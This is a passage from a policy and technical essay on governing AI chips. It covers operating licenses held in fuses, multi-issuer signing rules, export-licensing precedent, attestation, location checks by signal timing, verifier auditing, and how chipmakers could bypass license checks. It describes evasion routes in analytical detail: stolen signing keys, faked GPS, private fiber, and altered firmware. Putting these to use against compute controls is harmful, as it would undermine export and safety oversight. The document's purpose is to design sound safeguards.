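The chip's memory may not be able to record that many used licenses. Petrie suggests recording them in electronic fuses, which the chip can blow once and never restore, and guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds to spare. If each license takes one fuse, 100 fuses last 681 days. Restarts use up the fuses faster, because each one discards the current license and the next license takes another fuse. An owner who restarted a chip every day would use up 100 fuses in 100 days.

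Petrie's remedy is to give each license a larger allowance. To make 100 fuses last five years, each license would have to run for at least 18 days. Designers of new chips could instead add more fuses. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* estimates that daily licenses over five years would require about 2,000.

A longer license also delays any halt, because chips can keep using the licenses they already hold. The table assumes that chips run continuously and that each has just loaded one license and holds one spare.

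| Length of a license | Licenses a year for 100,000 chips | How long 100 fuses last | Longest a chip runs after issuing stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 36.5 million | 100 days | 2 days |
| 6.8 days | 5.4 million | 1.9 years | 14 days |
| 30 days | 1.2 million | 8.2 years | 60 days |
| 90 days | 0.4 million | 25 years | 180 days |

An owner who expects a halt will want several spare licenses. Petrie's licenses have no expiry date, so ten unused ones would provide 68 days of computing at any time. To discourage stockpiling, Petrie would have regulators demand an attestation that a chip has used its earlier licenses before they issue more. The issuer would then depend on whoever checks attestations. Licenses tied to a fresh random number are harder to hoard. An owner could request several in a row and load them all, but the chip would lose them if its power were cut.

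### Deciding, signing and delivering

Issuing a license involves deciding that the owner qualifies, signing the file and getting it to the chip. A different organization could do each of these jobs.

Signing is cheap. For 100,000 chips on weekly licenses it means one signature every six seconds, which any computer can manage. The newer design needs far more, because every security block wants its own license. With a thousand blocks on each of a million chips and two licenses per block per day, the issuer signs two billion a day, or about 23,000 a second. That takes a group of servers, but not an exotic one. (Over five years it comes to 3.65 trillion licenses. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* gives 36 trillion, ten times what its own inputs produce, which only makes its estimate of the risk of repeated random numbers more cautious.)

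If an official spent ten minutes deciding on each of 5.4 million licenses, the work would take about 900,000 hours a year, or some 500 full-time staff. An office would instead have to approve an owner or a data center once and let a computer renew the licenses until something changed. Petrie's paper allows for this. An application could state who owns the chips, where they are and what they are for, and a regulator that is satisfied can generate as many licenses per chip as it thinks prudent.

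When licenses renew automatically, the power to issue them lies with whoever controls the list of approved owners and chips, not whoever holds the signing key. Anyone who can add a chip to the list can get it licensed without using the key, and anyone who can delete a chip can stop its license from being renewed. A separate signing office adds little protection if its computer signs whatever the list contains. To act as a check, the office needs its own grounds for refusing, such as a limit on the number of chips per owner or a public record of approvals that it compares with each batch.

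Petrie leaves open which regulator should decide, but argues that it should probably not be the chipmaker, which has a conflict of interest. Petrie's example is that refusing licenses would bring a chipmaker bad publicity, but lost sales are a stronger reason. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes reports of $12 billion in deals between NVIDIA and Megaspeed, a company now under scrutiny in Washington, and says that some of the chips may have ended up in China. A chipmaker that issued licenses would have to decide whether to shut down a customer of that size because of a suspicion.

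CNAS was less strict about who issues licenses. In its 2024 proposal, a security module on the chip depends on a license key that "the manufacturer (or a regulator)" periodically renews, much like the product keys for commercial software. Chipmakers have experience with licensing, and O'Gara and colleagues cite Intel On Demand, which sells customers licenses to unlock features of chips they already own. But Intel earns money on each license, and its only reason to refuse one is that the customer hasn't paid. A chipmaker that enforced a safety or export rule would lose money by refusing licenses when the rule required it.

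The chipmaker could still deliver the licenses. In Petrie's scheme, the regulator decides and signs, then passes the files to the chipmaker, which distributes them from servers it already runs. This spares the regulator most of the technical work. The chipmaker can't forge or alter a license, because the signature check would fail. But it can withhold one, and the chip's owner couldn't tell whether the chipmaker had withheld the license or the regulator had refused it. Letting owners also collect their licenses directly from the regulator would solve this. Extra copies do no harm, since each license works on only one chip. For chips kept off the internet, Petrie notes that an owner could collect their identity numbers and apply by email.

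Government regulators have interests of their own. O'Gara and colleagues expect public bodies to be freer of commercial pressure than companies. But they warn that a body that can both watch and restrict chips could use this power to control the public, and that even an honest one would attract attackers. A chip owner in another country also worries that the regulator answers to a rival government. These are reasons to have more than one issuer.

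### All issuers or any issuer

Petrie suggests requiring several regulators, or some fraction of them such as two thirds, to sign each license. O'Gara and colleagues list license issuance by several parties as a problem for engineers to work on, since it could support shared control between countries. Neither paper works out the consequences for the chip's owner, which depend heavily on the rule for combining signatures.

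A data center in Malaysia could get its licenses from an American regulator, a Malaysian one or an international body. If the chips require signatures from all three, any one of them can stop the data center by not signing. If one signature is enough, any issuer can keep the data center running even if the other two object.

The two rules also fail in opposite ways. Suppose that at a given renewal, each issuer has a 1% chance of failing to answer and a 1% chance that a thief holds its key, and that these events are independent.

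| Signatures required | Issuers needed to stop a chip | Issuers needed to keep it running | Chance that failures to answer stop the chip | Chance that thieves can forge a license |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 | 3 | 3% | 0.0001% |
| Any two | 2 | 2 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Any one | 3 | 1 | 0.0001% | 3% |

A two-of-three threshold looks like a good compromise here because it makes both accidents rare, but two issuers can still combine to shut down a data center that the third wants open. If Malaysia joined the scheme only to protect its own data centers, it would want its signature to be sufficient. No threshold could also satisfy the United States if it joined to keep chips out of Chinese hands, because it would want its own signature to be necessary.

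The any-issuer rule also lets an owner refused by one issuer apply to another, so the most lenient issuer sets the standard for everyone. Issuers could reduce this problem by agreeing on common criteria and publishing their refusals. They could also divide the chips by country, so that each chip accepts licenses from only one issuer. This would prevent the problem, but an owner who was refused would have no other issuer to apply to.

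Another option is to make each issuer responsible for a different question. An export office would sign only to confirm that it has no evidence of diversion, and a safety regulator only to confirm that the owner has met its safety duties. All the signatures would still be necessary, but each issuer could withhold its own only for a narrow set of reasons. A court or an auditor would have to enforce that limit, because the chip can detect only that a signature is missing, not why.

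### Stolen keys, lost keys and silence

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends limiting the damage from a stolen license key by requiring several signatures, keeping keys in tamper-resistant hardware and using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft exposes only one batch.

Numbering the licenses can reveal that a signing key has been stolen. If a chip's attestation shows that it has used license 214 and the issuer has only reached 190, someone else has been signing licenses. This works only for chips whose owners still send in attestations, and a smuggler with a stolen key doesn't need to send them.

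Once the issuer discovers the theft, chips have to stop accepting licenses signed with the stolen key. In Petrie's 2024 design, the chipmaker can replace the regulator's public key with a firmware update. The 2025 design builds the public key into the circuit, which prevents tampering and mistakes but makes replacement impossible. A stolen key therefore works for the life of those chips, unless they also require a second issuer's signature.

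Losing a key is as serious as having it stolen. If an attacker destroyed every copy, no one could issue another license and the chips would stop working permanently. The standard safeguard is to keep encrypted backups in several places, although each backup is another copy that could be stolen.

Far more often, an issuer will fail to answer, perhaps because the network is down or the staff are away. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends licenses that last for days, to leave time to restore contact by satellite link or by carrying storage devices to the site. Such licenses would outlast a broken cable but not a political failure. The United States federal government shut down for 43 days in the autumn of 2025, long enough for a 6.8-day license to run out six times. Automatic renewal would have kept existing owners' chips licensed, provided that the servers stayed on and no chip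 needed a new decision.

A scheme can limit the disruption when an issuer fails to respond. An unlicensed chip could slow down instead of halting. A trustee could hold a small reserve of signed licenses and release them if the issuer misses a deadline, though the reserve would have to be guarded as closely as a signing key. The scheme could also require the issuer to send a signed refusal whenever it means to refuse a license. The trustee would then know that a missed deadline with no refusal was a fault, and that it should release the reserve.

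### The example of export licensing

In the United States, several departments already share decisions about export licenses for advanced chips, although these licenses govern the chips' shipment and not their use. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) receives the applications and issues the licenses. Under President Clinton's 1995 Executive Order 12981, the State, Defense and Energy departments may review the applications. A reviewing department has 30 days to recommend approval or denial. If it doesn't reply, Commerce may proceed as though it had no objection. Disagreements go to a committee of officials, then to a committee of assistant secretaries, then to a cabinet-level board and finally to the president.

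This procedure differs from both the all-issuers rule and the any-issuer rule. Only Commerce signs, and a department that objects can escalate the dispute but not veto the license. If a reviewer does nothing, the case goes forward, whereas under an all-issuers rule its inaction would stop the chips. The procedure keeps cases moving but gives up independence, because every department in it reports to the same president.

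Licensing decisions also depend heavily on the standard that reviewers apply. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, issued in January 2026, moved China-bound exports of NVIDIA's H200 and equivalent or weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions. The departments and the statute stayed the same, but applicants who could previously expect a refusal now had a chance of approval. An operating license would also need a default standard of review. A presumption in favor of renewal would make sense for a data center already in use, since stopping it costs more than delaying a shipment.

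A shared review of applications gives little protection against a change in the criteria, as the executive branch showed in November 2026. BIS (2026) announced an interim final rule on remote access to AI chips and said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quoted a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who had never before seen BIS issue a rule it did not write.

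The rule took effect on November 19, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters now need an export license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides significant computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold for significant computing power is 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H100 chips at about 15,800 units each. The rule also requires licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States.

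BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its export regulations, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The executive branch has since narrowed that position without a new statute. Johnson reports that Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to issue the interim final rule without the usual notice and comment beforehand. The public may comment until January 19, 2027, two months after the rule took effect.

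Under export law, data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a license. With operating licenses, a change like this could take effect much faster. CNAS suggested linking early operating licenses on exported chips to the terms of the export license. If a scheme did so with weekly licenses, an office that rewrote the terms on Monday could idle a data center in Singapore by the following Monday. The rule change alone could do this, even if the issuers signed honestly and the chipmaker delivered the licenses on time. A 90-day notice period for new criteria would give owners the same time to adjust that they have under export law. The issuers would refuse to shorten it except in a declared emergency.

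### Appeals

An owner who loses a license needs a decision on an appeal before the chips stop, and ordinary appeals are too slow. When the Commerce Department intends to deny an export license, its regulations give the applicant 20 days to respond. That is tolerable for an applicant waiting to ship goods, but even a chip with a new 6.8-day license would have been idle for almost two weeks by the end of that period, before anyone had considered the owner's reply.

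O'Gara and colleagues recommend judicial review, public reporting and whistleblower protection as safeguards against overreach, but do not adapt them to the pace of licensing. The obvious way to do so is to issue short licenses that keep the chips running on existing work while an appeal is pending. To refuse one, the regulator would have to show a court or tribunal why the particular case was too dangerous. Without this exception, an owner who was training a forbidden model could finish it during the appeal.

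A court can order an issuer to sign a license, but it can't sign on the issuer's behalf, and a foreign issuer may ignore the order. Designers could give the appeals body a key that chips would accept for short licenses, for example of one week each. The chip's owner would then have a remedy even if the issuer refused to cooperate. This would be a limited form of the any-issuer rule, with the same weakness. Anyone who captured or stole the appeals key could keep any chip running by repeatedly renewing its license.

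## Who should check the chips' reports?

A license issuer rarely sees a chip, so it relies on the verifier's assessment. A verifier can get a chip a license it should not have by wrongly passing it, or stop a chip by wrongly failing it, even though the verifier holds no license key.

Firmware checks are already routine, and NVIDIA has begun to check location too. A location verifier accountable to a government is still a proposal.

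### One check, step by step

The check starts with a challenge, a random number that must appear in the chip's signed report. Whoever relies on the report should choose this number. The attestation tool described in NVIDIA's *Command Reference* lets its user supply the number, which suits owners who are testing their own machines. But in a licensing scheme, an owner who chose the number could request a report while the chip was still compliant, save it, and submit it after changing the firmware.

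The chip measures its firmware and settings and signs the results together with the challenge. Software on the owner's computer then sends the report to the verifier. Intel says its checking service uses a client program to collect the report from NVIDIA's driver. The owner's computer can withhold the report, but any change to it would make the signature no longer match.

Next, the verifier must confirm that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip. The chip's certificate is signed with the key of another certificate, and so on up to a root certificate that NVIDIA controls. The verifier checks every signature in this chain and asks NVIDIA's status service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. NVIDIA FLARE is software that trains one model across several organizations, and a sample policy in the *Confidential Computing* part of its documentation also requires the status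 reply to match a fresh random number, so that no one can replay a reply from before a revocation.

The verifier then looks up the reference values for the driver and firmware versions that the chip reports. NVIDIA generates the firmware's values when it builds the firmware, according to its introduction to Fleet Intelligence. A match shows that the chip runs what NVIDIA released, but not that the release was safe. A dishonest chipmaker could also publish false values or certify a fake device.

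The verdict also depends on the verifier's policy. NVIDIA divides its result into separate claims, including whether the challenge matches and whether the measurements match. Users can write a policy file listing which claims must be true, so two users may reach different verdicts on the same report.

Finally, someone has to act on the verdict. In confidential-computing mode, which shields a customer's data from the machine's operator, an NVIDIA chip takes no work until the user or the management software marks it as ready. NVIDIA says attestation does not do this automatically. Fleet Intelligence only shows the result on the owner's dashboard. In a licensing scheme, the issuer would act by granting or refusing the next license.

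| Input or task | NVIDIA's service | Intel's service with a local verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Signed report | The GPU, through software on the owner's machine | The GPU, through Intel's client and NVIDIA's driver |
| Device certificates and their status | NVIDIA | NVIDIA |
| Reference values | NVIDIA | NVIDIA |
| Comparison | NVIDIA | Intel |
| Action on the verdict | The customer | The customer |

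Intel's service can therefore keep working when NVIDIA's checking service is down, and it would not repeat an error in NVIDIA's checking software. But if NVIDIA published a wrong reference value, both services would pass the same bad chip.

It also matters whose computer does the checking. NVIDIA's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* describes the company's cloud service as the most secure option, although the command-line tool checks locally by default. Someone who has tampered with the local machine can't use that access to alter a verifier in the cloud. A regulator has the same reason to distrust a verifier on the owner's machine, but it could run the local software on its own computer.

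### Measuring distance with a clock

A chip can pass all these steps in any country. To check its location, a landmark server at a known place sends the chip a fresh challenge and starts a clock. The chip signs the challenge and returns it, and the server stops the clock. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways, so:

maximum distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in ms ÷ 2

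A 12-millisecond round trip means the chip is within 1,200 kilometers of the server. It is usually much closer, because indirect cable routes, routers and signing all add to the time.

Whether 1,200 kilometers is precise enough depends on where the landmark server is. A circle with that radius around Singapore includes peninsular Malaysia but not mainland China, while one around Bangkok reaches well into the Chinese province of Yunnan. The Chinese border is only about 800 kilometers from Bangkok, so a chip would have to answer a server there within 8 milliseconds to prove that it was not in China. Proving this is still easier than proving the chip's exact location.

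An owner can delay the chip's reply, but this only makes the chip look farther away. Forwarding the challenge from a computer in Malaysia to a chip in China also adds time. Satellite positioning is much easier to fake. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, puts the cost of fooling GPS at as little as $200.

Verifiers who rely on timing can also underestimate how far away a chip is. The limit of 200 kilometers per millisecond applies to ordinary fiber, but radio and laser links through air or space reach about 300. A chip on such a link could be up to 1,800 kilometers away and still answer in 12 milliseconds. Verifiers may also be tempted to sharpen their estimates by assuming typical internet speeds. If ordinary traffic in a region covers only 100 kilometers per millisecond, a verifier might read 12 milliseconds as 600 kilometers.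 A smuggler with a private fiber line, which IAPS warns about, could avoid the congestion and be twice as far away.

A stolen key defeats the method, because an ordinary server in Malaysia could then respond in place of a chip in China. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* describes the chip's key as impossible to extract, but GeoComply sells location checks and would benefit from a mandate. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, write that someone with physical access to the chip might be able to extract the key. They propose recognizing each chip by quirks of its hardware instead. In small-scale tests, they re-identified up to 100% of GPUs this way.

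Smugglers also have the much easier option of keeping the chip off the internet so that it never answers. Broken chips, chips in storage and chips in isolated data centers don't answer either. If the verifier ignores silence, smugglers can escape detection by disconnecting their chips, but if it treats silence as a breach, it accuses many honest owners.

Even a perfect location check would give regulators only part of the information they want. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* distinguishes verifying a chip's location from verifying who uses it and for what. A Chinese company could rent a chip in Malaysia, and the chip would still pass the landmark server's location check.

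Critics and supporters draw different conclusions from these limits. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, called the Chip Security Act's approach unworkable for now and more likely to do harm than good. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that even an insecure check gives investigators an early signal and raises a smuggler's risk of being caught. That is a good reason to use timing to find suspects, but a weak reason to let it decide which chips may run.

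### What CSET recommends

CSET compared ways of locating chips on four criteria, which were whether a method is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the three researchers, described the comparison to Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. The researchers considered inspections in person, by mail and by video, as well as inventory software and geolocation, which includes satellite positioning, network mapping and signal timing. Only physical inspection and signal timing met all four criteria. The other methods failed on security, and some also failed on verifiability or accuracy.

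The researchers compared the two qualifying methods, physical inspections and timing, by simulating more than 10 million scenarios and estimating each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would find. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timing in any scenario. CSET concluded in the accompanying cost analysis that the best system would probably combine timing with a small number of inspections.

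The landmark servers would cost little. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Spread over a million chips, that is $2.50 to $12.50 per chip a year. IAPS had earlier expected a simple software system to cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The demonstration on NVIDIA's H100 chips used Google's cloud servers, so a full system might not need new ones. These figures don't include the cost of investigators to follow up the alerts.

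CSET would at first let each responsible company choose any method that met the four criteria, while the industry tested the options. BIS could later require the methods that worked best or leave the choice open.

CSET is stricter about who reports a missing chip. It wants one entity to know where each chip should be and to verify that it is there, however often the chip changes hands. BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties could do this. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Erich Grunewald of IAPS told Transformer that smugglers typically use a shell company in a third country, which imports the chips legally, sends them on to China and disappears. If each seller answered only for its own sale, nobody would answer for the chips once the shell company was gone.

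CSET would have a third party certified by BIS run the landmark and reporting servers, separately from whoever keeps the register. This would make cheating harder. Whoever keeps the register could hide a diversion by listing the missing chip as scrapped, and a server operator could hide one by reporting a falsely short round-trip time. If the same organization did both jobs, it could make the two records agree. Even with someone else running the servers, a chipmaker that kept the register would still be reporting on its own customers. If every change to the register were logged, BIS could see which chips had been listed as scrapped and ask to see the scrap.

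### Fleet Intelligence and the case for letting companies choose

NVIDIA now presents Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring service, as a tool against smuggling. NVIDIA said in its November announcement that the service lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the overhaul as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls.

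EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system estimates a chip's location from server data and communication delays. NVIDIA acknowledged that the system could indicate which country a chip was in but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026).

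Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. Tavenner cites one estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. NVIDIA requires only neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool, so a reseller or a company that runs its own data center can still decline it. The service also does not attest Hopper chips such as the H100, so it relies on what the owner's machine reports about them.

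NVIDIA can enforce the requirement through its control of supply. A chipmaker can make its customers accept checks faster than a regulator could, and without waiting for a statute. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American hardware seller with a hub in Malaysia, said his company would adopt the tool if it helped customers get approved for GPUs. He also worried that new American rules add a layer of compliance for honest customers in Malaysia.

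The drawback is that NVIDIA sells the chips, supplies the reference values, runs the servers and would be the first to learn that a large customer had lost some of its chips. A new chief compliance officer will report to the chief executive and the board. This gives the board its own source of information, but the officer still works for the company that would lose the sale.

Others would also leave more of the checking to companies. CNAS (2025) recommended that chip designers build location checks into their software so that owners could prove their chips were not in China. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit that supports the Chip Security Act, approves of the bill's flexibility and of making companies, rather than the government, show that chips are where they should be.

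Letting companies choose a method is useful while the methods are new, and isolated data centers will always need something other than timing over the internet. But a company that chooses freely may pick the method least likely to expose its customers. CSET's criteria reduce that risk during the trial period, provided that BIS decides whether a method meets them.

### Five possible verifiers

No government yet runs a large system of this kind, so the comparison below rests on what each candidate knows and stands to lose.

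| Verifier | Access | Main incentive | Who would pay | Most likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | Certificates, firmware and sales records | Keep customers | Chip buyers, through the price | Missed breaches |
| Certified third party | Whatever the chipmaker and the law provide | Keep its contract and certification | Exporters or government | Depends on who can replace it |
| Regulator | Export records, intelligence and legal powers | Avoid blame for a missed diversion | Taxpayers or license applicants | False alarms |
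| International body | Whatever member states allow | Keep the members' cooperation | Member states | Late or softened findings |
| Several in parallel | Different for each | Avoid being contradicted by the others | Whoever funds each one | Depends on how they combine verdicts |

A regulator can compare a suspicious reply with evidence that a private company may never see. BIS already uses trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry and inspections abroad. But it has few staff for the size of the trade, and the public is more likely to hear about a smuggled shipment than about a lawful chip that BIS wrongly flagged. Foreign owners also may not want the American government to keep a record of where their data centers are.

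A certified third-party verifier avoids some of these problems, but only under the right contract. If the chipmaker hires the verifier and can replace it, the verifier has much the same reason to overlook breaches as the chipmaker itself. If BIS alone can dismiss it, the verifier may flag too many chips out of caution. A fixed fee, funded by a levy on all exported chips and paid whatever the verifier finds, would reduce its incentive to overlook breaches. Penalties for false alarms as well as missed breaches would reduce excessive flagging. The verifier would still need the chipmaker to supply device certificates and firmware that answers the landmark servers.

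An international body makes the most sense if states agree to limit what their chips do. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argues that there are workable ways to verify such agreements, and that research and policy now could reduce their cost and the security concerns they raise. States might accept an international verifier that reported only whether a chip passed and kept the chip's exact location secret, but they would be less likely to accept one that depended on a single American company's reference values.

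For export enforcement, CSET's certified third party looks better than either the chipmaker or the regulator alone, as long as the third party only measures and BIS investigates the alerts. The jobs are divided this way because even a good verifier would raise many false alarms. Suppose it checks a million exported chips, 10,000 of which are in the wrong country. If it flags 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it produces 9,000 correct alerts and 9,900 false ones.

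This is a good result for an investigator, because nearly half of the flagged chips are in the wrong country, compared with one in a hundred chips overall. But a license issuer that refused every flagged chip would stop 9,900 lawful ones. So the issuer should ask for a second measurement or an inspection before it refuses a license, and the owner should receive the evidence along with the verdict so that they can contest it.

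Using several verifiers can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. The table covers three verifiers, each with the same error rates as in the example, assuming they make mistakes independently.

| When a chip fails | Lawful chips wrongly failed | Diverted chips missed |
|---|---|---|
| Single verifier fails it | 1% | 10% |
| Any one of three fails it | 3% | 0.1% |
| At least two of three fail it | 0.03% | 2.8% |
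| All three fail it | 0.0001% | 27% |

Requiring two of three verifiers to agree looks best for licensing because it reduces both false acceptances and false rejections, but the verifiers would share some mistakes. Three services that take their reference values from NVIDIA will all accept the same wrong value, and three that use the same landmark servers will all accept the same false time. Making them independent would require at least separate landmark servers, which could triple the cost of those servers. A cheaper arrangement is to let one verifier check every chip and a second repeat a small, random share of the checks.

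### Checking the verifier

Companies that issue certificates for websites already undergo outside audits. VikingCloud (2025), one such company, published an independent accountant's opinion on its controls. The accountant did not examine the controls of customers or others who rely on the certificates, and warned that human error and deliberate circumvention can defeat any system of controls. A similar audit could establish that a chip verifier followed its procedures, but the auditor would have to test the verifier's verdicts to find out whether they were correct.

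If the verifier has to keep every signed report, with its challenge and certificates, an auditor can test the verifier by repeating some of its checks. NVIDIA's command-line tool can already read a stored report from a file. The auditor also needs the reference values and revocation records from the date of the original check, since a version that was acceptable in March may not be acceptable in June.

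If a verifier wrongly passes 1% of reports, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If the verifier instead favors just ten chips out of 100,000 by passing reports that should fail, the chance falls to 3%. Auditors should therefore also pick cases by risk, such as the chips of the largest customers or chips that failed several times and then suddenly passed.

Auditors can't recalculate a round-trip time, because the only evidence is the landmark server's own clock. They can instead measure it again from a different server, without telling the first server's operator which chips they have chosen.

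Another test is to plant chips for which the correct result is already known. An auditor could lease chips through an intermediary and leave them on a firmware version that NVIDIA has since revoked. It could also keep chips in Germany that are registered as being in Malaysia. The verifier should fail all of these. The auditor should also plant lawful chips on slow or unusual network connections to see how often the verifier raises a false alarm. Only the auditor and a few officials at BIS should know which chips are planted.

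A verifier that catches all 20 planted breaches in a test could still be missing up to 14% of real ones, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show a miss rate below about 1%, it would have to catch 300 out of 300. An auditor could plant that many over several years, but planted cases only test for the kinds of cheating the auditor has thought of.

Physical inspection can reveal the others. CSET would use inspectors mainly to follow up leads. Those visits would show how many alerts were false, but not how many breaches the verifier had missed, because no one would visit the chips that passed. Inspectors should therefore also check some passing chips, chosen at random and at short notice. The inspector would find the chip by its serial number, send it a fresh challenge on the spot and compare the identifier in the signed reply with the register. If a server had been sending the reports with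 a stolen key, the inspector would not find the chip. The inspector should also count the other chips in the hall, since the register may not list all of them.

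## Can the chipmaker bypass the other parties?

An inspector who sends a chip a fresh challenge still has to trust the firmware that generates the response, and the chipmaker wrote and signed that firmware. Similarly, a license issuer that keeps its signing key perfectly secure can still lose control of the chips if the chipmaker decides which key they accept.

In the simplest detailed design, the chipmaker does decide this. Petrie stores the regulator's public key in the firmware file and relies on the chipmaker's signature to stop owners from changing it. That creates a short chain:

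1. A program that the factory fixed in the chip accepts any firmware the chipmaker has signed.
2. The firmware contains the regulator's public key and the code that checks licenses.
3. The chip runs if that code finds a license that matches the key.

The chipmaker controls the second link. It could sign a firmware release containing a different public key, keep the matching signing key and issue licenses itself. It could also leave out the license check, or write firmware that halts chips with valid licenses. The regulator's key would still be secret, but it would no longer control whether chips run.

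People other than the chipmaker's managers could also bypass the other parties. Petrie warns that an outsider could steal the firmware signing key or get an employee to add a backdoor.

Someone also has to install the altered release. An owner who wants to escape licensing will do so willingly, but a release that halts chips would have to look like an ordinary update. The counter that blocks old firmware would then prevent a return to the earlier release. Once an altered version 9 has raised the counter, the chip cannot run the unaltered version 8, and only the chipmaker can sign a version 10.

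### Why attestation may not reveal it

A verifier should reject altered firmware because its fingerprint is not among the reference values. But the chipmaker can add that fingerprint to them, and even an independent verifier such as Intel's would then accept the firmware.

If a regulator responded by approving every fingerprint itself, the chipmaker could still certify a key stored on an ordinary server as belonging to a genuine chip. The server would then report the approved fingerprint while the real chip ran the altered firmware.

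Like operating licenses themselves, most of the remedies below are only proposals, although engineers have already built some of the parts.

### Fixing the regulator's key in hardware

O'Gara and colleagues propose storing the license issuer's public key in memory that nobody can modify. The chipmaker then couldn't replace the key, but if firmware still checks the license, the chipmaker could release a new version that ignores the key.

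*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* moves the license check into hardware as well, with the key wired into every security block. Firmware may carry messages to and from the blocks, but they don't rely on anything outside themselves to verify a license. A new firmware release therefore can't start an unlicensed chip, though it could stop a licensed one by failing to deliver its licenses.

The chipmaker still designs the circuit, so it could include a route through the chip that avoids every block, or design blocks that also accept a second key. The proposed defense is to audit the layout, then take apart a sample of finished chips and compare images of them with the design. One block is small enough to study closely, with about 40,000 transistors compared with 80 billion in an H100. The auditors would also have to confirm that thousands of copies match it and that every route through the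 chip passes through several of them.

### Requiring a second signature

Another approach leaves the license check in firmware but stops the chipmaker from changing that firmware unilaterally. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* is an open-source design for a security component that chipmakers can build into data-center chips, including GPUs. Both the chipmaker and the chip's owner must sign Caliptra's firmware.

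The protection from the second signature depends on where the chip gets the owner's public key. Unless the chip has a copy fixed in hardware, Caliptra reads the key from the firmware file when the chip powers on. Someone with only the chipmaker's signing key could then create an owner key pair, put its public key in the file and supply both signatures. The chip would accept the file at its next cold start. Its attestation would show the unfamiliar owner key, but a verifier would again be relying on certificates from the chipmaker.

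To prevent this, a chip designer can store a fingerprint of the owner's key in one-time fuses. Caliptra then rejects any firmware that lacks that owner's signature. The fuses are optional. OpenTitan, another open-source security chip, similarly relies on authorized boot keys in one-time-programmable memory because, as its *Mask ROM Signature Verification Module* explains, anyone can sign a file with an arbitrary key and enclose the matching public key.

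The order of the checks matters too. In OpenTitan's *Secure Boot*, the chip's creator signs an early stage of the firmware and the owner signs the next. The creator's stage checks the owner's signature, so the creator could sign a new version that skips the check.

| How the chip checks the second signature | What the chipmaker would need to act alone |
|---|---|
| With a key from the firmware file | A second key pair of its own |
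| In an earlier stage that only the chipmaker signs | A new version of that stage |
| In a fixed program, with a key recorded in fuses | Wrong fuse settings at the factory, or a hidden function in the circuit |

Caliptra's second signer, the owner, is also the wrong one for a licensing scheme, because the owner is often a cloud company, the party the license is supposed to restrain. The owner's signature protects it from new restrictions, but the owner and the chipmaker could still remove the license check together. A regulator could replace the owner as second signer, though the owner would then lose that protection, or designers could add a third signature.

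The double signature may also not cover the firmware that checks licenses. In its simpler mode, Caliptra checks its own firmware but only records fingerprints of the chip's other firmware. If the license check were in that other firmware, the chipmaker could change it without the second signer's approval.

### Sharing approval of updates

Petrie and Aarne generalize the second signature to k-of-n approval. If three of five parties must approve each release and the chipmaker is one of the five, it needs two others to approve. As with Caliptra, the code that counts the signatures has to be stored where the chipmaker can't change it alone.

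The approvers could also take over publishing the reference values from the chipmaker. If the chipmaker gave them the source code and build tools, each could compile the firmware, confirm that it matched the file awaiting signature, and then publish its fingerprint. But AI chip designs are generally proprietary, and approvers who receive only the finished file can't make this comparison.

Approval would also have to cover every processor that could interfere with the check. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that each NVIDIA GPU contains 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors. Some of these serve as a system processor with full access to everything in the GPU. If the system processor accepted firmware signed only by the chipmaker, the chipmaker might use it to bypass the license check.

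One way to avoid this is to put the guard outside the AI chip, as with the interlock that counts operations. Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising place, partly because another company can make it. Amazon is already replacing the network cards in its NVIDIA NVL72 server racks with its own. The network card's maker would then sign the guard's firmware instead of the AI chip's maker, so the approvers would have to watch the card's maker.

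### Supervising the device keys

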